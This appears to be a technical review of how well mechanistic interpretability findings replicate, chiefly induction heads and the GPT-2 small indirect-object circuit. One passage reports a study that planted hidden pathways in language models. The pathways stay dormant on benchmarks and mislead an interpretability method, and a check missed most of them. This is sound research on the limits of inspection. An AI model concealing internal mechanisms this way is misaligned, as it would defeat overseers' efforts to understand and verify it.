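# Independent replication of headline mechanistic interpretability results

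## What counts as replicating a finding about a network's insides?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the parts and steps inside it. Developers design the training process that adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, but they don't write the steps themselves, so researchers have to work out what method the network ended up with. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compare this to reverse engineering an engine by taking it apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis.

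Nearly every introduction to mechanistic interpretability repeats the same handful of results. A result replicates if other people look for themselves and find the same thing. Published claims in the social and behavioural sciences have often failed this test. Nosek and Errington (2020) report in *What is replication?* that six projects tried to replicate 190 claims and succeeded with 90. The evidence for interpretability is patchier. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that many of its techniques depend on many settings, that results vary with factors that look irrelevant, and that papers often underreport how reproducible their findings are.

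### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something back. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

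$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m_\ell$ is what its MLP adds. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step inside each layer.) Since layers only ever add, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that any part wrote along the way. That is why researchers can speak of the contribution of a single part at all.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the last token of the prompt, a head compares a "query" vector from that position with a "key" vector from every position so far, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the last position's vector. A head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" can therefore copy information about Mary to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next token. An MLP (multi-layer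 perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, using two linear maps with a nonlinear function in between. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For the prompt above, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" about 68% and "John" about 2%. Researchers often summarize the scores as the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for the main wrong one. Here it is ln(68.3/2.3), or about 3.4. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recommends it over raw probability because anything that raises both names' scores equally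 cancels out.

### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers study what a head does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value from another prompt. If the logit difference collapses, the head was probably doing something the task needed, but the replacement itself can also do damage. Later layers may never receive a zero from that head in normal operation, and an average can be just as unusual. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that lie around a circle, whose average is at the centre, where no real output falls.

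Activation patching uses an original prompt and an altered one. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", but changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the right answer "John". Researchers run the model on both prompts and store its internal values, then run the altered prompt again with one attention head's output replaced by its output from the original run. If the prediction shifts back towards "Mary", that head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the original, tests whether the model needs the head to predict "Mary".

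Researchers repeat this for every part and connection and keep the ones that matter. The result is a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that, on their account, carries out the task. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. If the circuit gives a logit difference of 3.0 on the Mary prompt with everything else ablated, and the whole model gives 3.4, the circuit has kept about 88% of the effect. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of behavioural variance. They also note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Because usage varies, two teams could agree about every head and still disagree about whether the circuit is faithful.

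The best-known findings include the induction head, an attention head that, after a sequence A B ... A, attends to the earlier B and predicts it again. Its discoverers linked these heads to in-context learning, a model's improvement from material earlier in the same prompt. Another is the circuit for indirect-object identification (IOI), a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small that, on the original account, picks out "Mary" in sentences like the one above. A third comes from a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. It used sines and cosines, a Fourier method that Sharkey and colleagues say researchers understood only in retrospect. Finally, sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, have produced directions ("features") that people can often label by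 the text that activates them.

### Rerun, reimplementation, transfer test, re-test

People use "replication" for at least four activities, and they support different conclusions.

A rerun uses the original authors' released code and the original model to check whether the same numbers come out. Interpretability has an advantage over psychology here because its research subject is a file, and a second team can often download the identical one. The numbers can still change, however. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics card, and several of their detection scores shifted by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute this to numerical steps that come out differently on different hardware, and report only averages over many configurations. A mismatch is therefore weak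 evidence against a claim until someone has traced the cause. A match shows that the code produces the published numbers, but the rerun repeats any bug in the code.

In a reimplementation, researchers write the experiment again from its description and run it on the same or an equivalent model. One example is TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that attempts the IOI analysis using an open-source library for inspecting language models. Success makes it much less likely that a coding error explains the original result, and shows that the description was good enough to work from. Failure could come from a mistake in the original, a mistake in the new code, or a detail the paper left out.

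A transfer test looks for the same mechanism in a different model, a different size, or a different random seed (the starting point of a training run). Success widens the claim, but failure may show only that the other model works differently. Nosek and Errington give an example from physiology. Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that nerves signal chemically, but later attempts to repeat the experiment, including his own, failed. Loewi had originally used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond far less visibly to the chemical. The original finding was right, but the experiment depended on the season in a way nobody had known.

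A re-test keeps the original model and changes the measure, the intervention or the inputs. It is the best of the four at catching a result that depended on one lucky choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that activation patching can give different answers depending on how the researcher corrupts the prompt and which metric they use. When a re-test fails, the new measure may be at fault, so the re-tester needs to justify preferring it.

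Nosek and Errington define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, so a positive result must raise confidence in the claim and a negative result must lower it. By that standard, a search for the IOI circuit in a newer model replicates the claim "language models do it this way" but not the claim "GPT-2 small does it this way", because a negative result would not lower confidence in the second claim. When it is unclear which claim a paper makes, its defenders can dismiss a failed transfer test as irrelevant and count a successful one as support. Nosek and Errington recommend that researchers commit in advance, where they can, to taking either outcome seriously.

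### The layers of a claim

A headline result usually combines several claims, and a replication can confirm one without settling the others. The indirect object identification (IOI) result includes roughly these claims: GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences correctly; certain attention heads cause it to do so; those heads carry out a particular algorithm, in which some suppress the repeated name and others copy the remaining one; and other models do the same.

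The easiest layer to check is whether the phenomenon exists. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, found that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of IOI prompts right. The other layers can be tested only on models that can do the task, because a model that can't has no mechanism for it to find.

A replication can roughly confirm which parts of a network matter without reproducing the reported score. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an automated system that repeats and criticises interpretability projects. One of the projects, carried out by an AI research agent, studied how a model predicts acronyms. The repeat found circuits that overlapped with the reported one, but the correlation used to score the circuit was 0.72 instead of 0.66 in all three evaluation runs. A project on unanswerable questions had a worse problem, because ablating the proposed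 circuit had only 0.73 times the impact of ablating random parts. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the circuit contains the important parts.

It is harder to establish what algorithm a network uses than which parts are involved. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that a head matters while several explanations of what the head does still fit the data. Later parts of the network can also compensate for a missing head, so the measured effect combines the loss of the head's contribution with any compensation for it. Neuroscientists found the same problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but the birds recover after a permanent lesion to that region.

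Liu and Chen show that an intervention can produce the right answer without revealing how the model normally reaches it. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that stay inactive on every benchmark prompt and leave normal behaviour unchanged. They then applied distributed alignment search, a popular method that learns which direction in a model's activations to swap between two runs. With the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of the method's successes on a task about "he" and "she" ran mostly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models (Pythia is a family of open models built for research), at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions showed the warning sign of such a pathway. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check missed nearly all the planted pathways that kept each neuron within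 its usual range.

### When is it the same mechanism in another model?

The last layer is whether the account holds for other models, which better measurement on the original model cannot settle. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats this as a problem of sampling from a population. A model instance is one architecture with one set of starting weights and one body of training data. A study of GPT-2 small therefore has a sample of one, and nobody can say what population it represents, because existing models reflect particular research and commercial interests.

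Judging a replication also requires a definition of "the same circuit." The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two training runs. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond. Functional correspondence means that parts in both models do the same job, wherever they sit. Developmental correspondence means that they appear at a similar point in training, say after two billion tokens. Positional correspondence means that they sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth. Relational correspondence means that they connect to other parts in similar ways; an induction head, for instance, depends on an earlier head that passes along information about the previous token. Configurational correspondence means that they occupy a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

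Of these, Trott treats only function as strictly necessary and the others as adding confidence. The criteria can disagree even for models that differ only in random seed. Across Pythia seeds, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token appeared at consistent times in training but in much less consistent locations. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found something similar for ambiguous words. Seeds of the smallest Pythia model learned to tell word senses apart along much the same course, but the key heads were in different layers. Some of those seeds would have failed a transfer test that checked only the original location.

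One might object that none of this matters, because perhaps interpretability researchers should just map the few models that society depends on, using automated tools to find the circuits afresh each time. Trott replies that the field seems to want general findings, and that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the automatically produced maps resemble each other. This reply seems right for a science of neural networks, but the objection still mostly holds for an engineer who has to check one deployed model.

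### Who counts as independent?

A replication is strictly independent when no original author took part and the original team had no say over its design or publication. Several common arrangements fall short. Original authors sometimes invite another group to check a finding before they publish it. The invited group does its own work, but the authors chose it, may have advised it, and have less reason to publicize a check that went badly. Former colleagues may have no formal stake in the result but still share the original team's habits and assumptions.

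Some authors retest their own results. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues used an automated search method to find an IOI circuit, which Rai and colleagues describe as a reproduction of the original. Conmy was also an author of the original, so although the new method makes this a real test, it is not an outsider's test. An author who reports that their own earlier claim failed deserves more credence than one who reports that it survived, because they are arguing against their own interest.

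Having new people replicate a finding is also different from using a new method. Someone outside the original team may only rerun its released code, while a former member who designs a new intervention may reuse very little of that code. Otherwise separate replications can also rely on the same software. Liu and Chen ran all four of their models through TransformerLens, which the public IOI notebook also uses, and an error in such a popular library could affect several replications without anyone noticing.

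## Do induction heads appear in other people's models, and do they explain in-context learning?

The induction head is the easiest headline finding to look for. Anyone with an open model can run the test, which needs only random tokens and access to the model's attention weights. Researchers at Anthropic first described these heads in very small transformers in 2021. A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that they might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Researchers outside Anthropic have since found induction heads in a wide range of models. They still dispute the claim about in-context learning, partly because people use the term to mean different things.

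### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next token. Two attention heads in different layers can produce "sat" in four steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. At "sat", it adds information about "cat" to the residual stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the residual stream. Its key at "sat" therefore contains the information that the preceding token was "cat".
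3. At the second "cat", the induction head's query represents the current token. It matches the key at "sat", so the head puts most of its attention there.
4. The head copies what it attends to, which raises the logit of "sat".

Researchers call step 2 key composition, because one head builds its keys from another head's output. If we ignore rescaling and the rest of the model, the match score between the last position $n$ and an earlier position $i$ is

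$$(W_Q x_n)\cdot(W_K x_i) + (W_Q x_n)\cdot(W_K P x_{i-1}).$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for the token at position $j$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the induction head's queries and keys. $P$ is the transformation the previous-token head applies to a token's vector before adding the result to the next position. Induction depends on the term containing $P$, which is large when tokens $n$ and $i-1$ are the same. A one-layer model has no such term, because no earlier head has moved anything from $i-1$ to $i$. As expected, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models.

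Models can produce this behaviour in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a mechanism that uses positions. An early head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head shifts the position forward by one and attends there. This mechanism changes the query instead of the key, and it works only in models that add position information to the residual stream. GPT-2 does this, but the models in the 2022 paper did not.

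Tracing either route through the weights of a large model is hard, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the next one only from an earlier copy of the sequence. To score prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged a head's attention from each token to the tokens right after earlier copies of that token. To score copying, they measured how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to other tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1.

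The paper's appendix misstates the prefix-matching score, which could mislead anyone reimplementing it. It describes attention to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which in the example above would be "The" instead of "sat". The rest of the paper makes the intended meaning clear, and later teams have used the right version.

### What the 2022 paper claimed

Olsson and colleagues made two separate claims, one of which is that induction heads form suddenly. They examined training checkpoints from 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, prefix-matching scores rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens.

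In-context learning improved during the same part of training. They measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, and it usually falls later in a text. The gap between the two losses grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training, in both small and large models. A gap of 0.4 means that the probability given to the correct token is, on a geometric average, about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

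The other claim is that the heads cause most of this improvement, even in large models. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for it preliminary and indirect, and rated its strength separately for each type of model. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. For small models with MLPs, they considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that the heads cause most of it. They had no ablations for the large models, because running one for every head at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute.

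They also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number the model learns and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. This gives a head what it would otherwise need a previous-token head to supply. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely do, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. That is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump in a small model. It says much less about a 40-layer model, which has room for many other mechanisms.

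For the large models, the argument rests mostly on induction heads forming at about the same time as in-context learning improves. As Olsson and colleagues themselves acknowledged, the main weakness is that models may learn at that point how to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, so two changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous.

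### Outsiders find the heads

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers who were already studying induction heads to comment, and published two replications alongside the paper. Adam Scherlis reported that a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reliably found the heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, with previous-token heads in one layer and induction heads in the next. This was a reimplementation on equivalent models, and it included a stricter test than the original scores. The team overwrote a head's attention weights with an idealised pattern and checked how much of the head's usefulness survived. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, the share recovered is

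$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L}.$$

For the previous-token head, the idealised pattern attended only to the preceding token and recovered 99% of the head's effect. For the induction head, a pattern that attended to the first token of the text and to exact A B ... A matches recovered about 65%. Adding longer matches, in which two tokens in a row agree with the earlier text, recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter or so came from attention that this simple description leaves out. The team also confirmed that the match depends mainly on key composition and that the induction head copies tokens, with some fuzziness between tokens of similar meaning.

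Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used the behavioural definition to find candidate heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, an open family of models, mostly from the middle layers onward. On a passage whose first paragraph appears twice, head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL attended from nearly every repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. Lieberum called the candidates "potential" induction heads, a justified caution because the behavioural test does not show whether a head uses key composition or the position-based route. In Trott's terms, the test establishes functional correspondence between models but not relational correspondence.

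Neither replication tested whether the heads form suddenly or whether they drive in-context learning. The replications were also not strictly independent, because the original authors chose the replicators and published the results.

People outside the original team have since run similar tests on many more models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Their study is not fully independent of the original team, because they computed their scores with TransformerLens, whose co-creator Neel Nanda was a core contributor to the 2022 paper. But the score is simple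 enough to write from scratch, and a shared bug could hardly explain why ablating the high-scoring heads reliably damages copying.

### When the heads form

The sudden onset has also held up. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints and found that induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, close to the start of the window Olsson and colleagues reported. With so few checkpoints, however, this is better evidence of an early rise than of a sharp one.

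Trott studied half of the mechanism, the heads that attend to the previous token, in finer detail. He ran nine random seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, most of them early in training. He scored each head by its average attention from each token to the one before it. The strongest head's score began to climb between about steps 512 and 2,000 in every model. A single curve fitted to all seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variation. The trajectories of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of two models of different sizes at 0.95.

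Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached higher peaks. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and the layers also matched poorly across sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether an induction head in the same model uses their output, so the result makes it more plausible that induction develops along a common course but doesn't establish it.

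The agreement on timing may partly reflect shared training settings. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation combining batch size (how much text the model sees per update) and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. If so, the figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to Anthropic's training setup, and a different figure from a team with different settings would not be a failed replication. The paper also found that formation depends on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text and how reliably one predicts the other. Lieberum had guessed something similar in 2022, after seeing a model learn induction on artificial data with a context of only four tokens.

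Theory also supports this, at least in a simplified case. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length.

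### Redundant heads make ablations hard to read

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) show in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* how ablating induction heads, the natural test of whether they drive in-context learning, can mislead. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small puzzle. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the two. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them was useless.

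The model's accuracy stayed at 50%, the chance level for two labels, for a while before jumping to 99.99% as induction heads formed. This reproduces the abrupt change in a setting without language. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Ablating the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and ablating any other single head had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues also found that the model scored about 98% with only the strongest head, and about 98% with only the other seven. Because either group could do nearly the whole task alone, removing one head at a time hid how much the heads contributed together.

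The connections between layers were redundant too. Three previous-token heads fed several induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. The diagram of two heads in a row therefore describes the smallest working unit, and a trained model may contain many overlapping copies of it. Singh and colleagues also intervened during training, holding some internal values fixed while the rest of the network learned. They identified three subcircuits that develop gradually and whose interaction may produce the apparently sudden jump. One copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had treated as easy.

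### Ablating induction heads in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated many heads at once in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads) with averages. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

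They measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new case correctly after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt. In one task, the model had to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in Q A Q A, and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it had to distinguish fruit–animal word pairs from furniture–profession pairs. Without examples, both models scored close to 50%, as expected from guessing. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples.

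| Model and task | Nothing ablated | Top 1% induction | Random 1% | Top 3% induction | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

These effects are large for so few heads and contrast clearly with those for random heads. In the word-pair task, the examples never contained the same combination of category members as the question, so exact repetition of words could not solve it. The result therefore fits the idea that induction heads can match categories as well as identical tokens.

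Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads running and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the repeated-letters task, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads in Llama cut accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as far as full ablation did. In InternLM, blocking it in the top 3% cut accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when those heads were ablated. This ties the damage to the induction pattern itself, not just to other functions the same heads might have.

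Results were less consistent on ordinary language tasks, where Crosbie and Shutova measured how much of the gain from ten examples disappeared after ablation. In Llama, ablating the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the gain for judging whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. For sentiment, it removed more than all of the gain. On a hate-speech dataset, though, ablating the top 1% in Llama did not hurt performance considerably more than ablating random heads. Some other tasks dropped out of the analysis because the examples hadn't helped the unablated model.

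*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even stronger effect on artificial sequences. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept a little of its ability. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that induction heads are necessary for picking up patterns in token sequences, but weaker evidence about in-context learning in general, because induction would be expected to matter most on artificial sequences.

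### A competing explanation

Yin and Steinhardt argue that many such ablations attribute to induction heads effects that come from a different group of heads. In 2023 and 2024, two other teams found that some heads carry a compact summary of the task a prompt demonstrates, called a function vector (FV). For instance, if a prompt pairs words with their opposites, researchers can extract a vector from these heads and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, and the model still produces opposites.

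To find FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples so that the examples no longer taught the task, inserted the average, and measured how far the model's score for the right answer rose:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the head's average output on good prompts, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's score for the right answer $y$.

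The top 2% of heads by function vector (FV) score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on FV score. Ablating many of the top induction heads is therefore likely to ablate some FV heads too.

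In Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, as in earlier work, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing FV heads. They then repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of FV heads. In models above a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage, and the difference grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

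Redundancy probably doesn't explain this result. Yin and Steinhardt ablated up to 20% of all heads, so few strong induction heads can have been left to compensate, apart from those they deliberately spared. A stronger objection is that the spared heads, which score highly on both measures, may be the ones through which induction contributes to few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt reply that FV heads outside the top 2% for induction are still crucial. That cut-off doesn't isolate pure FV heads, because FV heads usually rank high for induction. However, even a head at the 90th percentile may do little induction in absolute terms, since only a small minority of heads do much of it. (Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of Llama's heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or more.) The objection therefore limits what the experiment can show about heads that do both jobs, but the experiment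 still shows that a model can learn from examples after losing its more specialised induction heads.

The training history suggests that both sides may be partly right. In the Pythia models, FV heads appeared around step 16,000, long after induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that many FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, and they never saw the reverse. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads formed and kept improving as FV heads strengthened. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism, which later takes over. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still form, rather than ablating heads in a finished model.

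### Two measures of in-context learning

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied the fall in a model's loss over the course of a text, but noted that most people used the term for few-shot performance. Later researchers often tested their hypothesis with few-shot accuracy anyway. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, predicting that a surname will reappear in a novel lowers the loss late in the text, but does not require working out a task from examples.

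Yin and Steinhardt measured both few-shot accuracy and the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and the two measures ranked the heads differently. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed the loss difference more than ablating FV heads did, again with the overlapping heads left intact. Ablating FV heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. The few-shot result therefore contradicts a popular reading of the 2022 paper more than it contradicts what Olsson and colleagues proposed.

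Yin and Steinhardt's results also weaken the original hypothesis. Ablating induction heads affected the loss measure more than ablating FV heads, but the gap shrank as models grew, and a larger effect than FV heads does not show that induction heads cause most of the improvement. In the smallest models, ablating either group changed the loss difference no more than ablating random heads, whereas the 2022 ablations had found a clear effect in small models. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and kept later attention patterns fixed, while Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads, let those patterns change, and spared heads with high FV scores. Because the designs differ, this isn't a clean failure to replicate, but the small-model result needs to be retested with one method applied to both sets of models.

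The results differ again on a third measure, the score for completing copied sequences used in *Reading Without a Reader*. Removing the top induction head in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model lowered this score by 1.41, a large drop, but removing the whole MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. So attention heads are not the only parts that matter, even on a task made for induction heads. Across the eight models, those with higher induction scores tended to gain more from context (a rank correlation of 0.57), but with so few models that could easily be chance (p = 0.139).

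The split between few-shot accuracy and falling loss has reappeared in newer kinds of model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard transformer with a "grown" model, which gains layers during training, and a "looped" one, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. When each kind of head was ablated, the top 2% of the other kind were again excluded. Removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads in all three models. For predicting later tokens, induction heads eventually mattered more than FV heads in the grown and looped models. Those two models also depended more on induction heads than the standard one did, for both few-shot performance and later-token prediction. A model's reliance on induction heads can therefore vary with its architecture, even if nearly all models have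 them.

The choice of tasks probably matters as well. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the answer is always a label such as "Foo" that already appears in the prompt, so a head can find the right example and copy its label. Yin and Steinhardt drew most of their tasks from a collection that includes operations such as capitalising a word, where the answer will often be missing from the prompt and so can't be literally copied. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's ablations while sparing the top FV heads would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from the overlap between heads.

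### More induction, but not more learning

If induction heads drove few-shot learning, one might expect a model trained to develop more of them to learn better from examples. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added snippets to the training text in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appears twice in a row, at a rate that started at 50% and fell gradually to zero. Other models got snippets with the second copy reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation, and the results are averages over three seeds.

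In the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers. The snippets did not improve the models' few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best snippet-trained models were within 0.3 points of those trained on natural text alone. On a suite of simple function tasks, the natural-text model was clearly ahead at 1 billion parameters.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. In the models trained only on natural text, scores on the function tasks fell by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5%, from the smallest model to the largest. In the models trained on repeated snippets, they fell by 4.9%, 10.3% and 14.5%. The extra induction activity apparently made the models less dependent on particular heads. This supports a distinction that the earlier disputes often blur. A high prefix-matching score shows that a head can do induction, but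 not that the model needs that head for a given task.

The experiment is less decisive about whether induction helps learning. The snippets displaced natural text, and the models trained on them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, which could have cancelled out a benefit. At 1 billion parameters, the intervention didn't strengthen induction, which peaked earlier and higher in the natural-text model. Some of the ablation figures are noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model *raised* its score by 17%, compared with the 22.6% drop from removing induction heads. Because Sabry and Belz did not exclude FV heads from the ablation, some of the damage they attribute to induction may be due to the overlap between the two types of head that Yin and Steinhardt identified.

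## Does the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect objects survive re-testing?

The IOI circuit is a much more detailed claim than the induction head. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) assigned roles to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and explained how they work together. Researchers have studied this circuit more than any other in a language model. Many of them re-tested it on the original model, and the heads' assigned roles have held up better than the circuit's scores.

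### How the circuit picks out Mary

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. Three kinds of head do most of this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". They write into the residual stream that the name has appeared before, and where.
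2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up that information. They pass it into the queries of later heads, which steers those heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", look back at the names. Because of the steering they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to, which raises Mary's logit.

The other four classes play smaller parts. Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", but the circuit uses their output to mark John's position, not to predict "went". Negative name movers lower Mary's logit. Backup name movers copy Mary when the regular name movers are missing. The circuit has three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, two negative name movers, eight backup name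 movers and nine heads that detect the repetition.

Several kinds of evidence support these roles. Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. They also used the name movers' weights to simulate each head attending to a name. That name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to John, as the account predicts.

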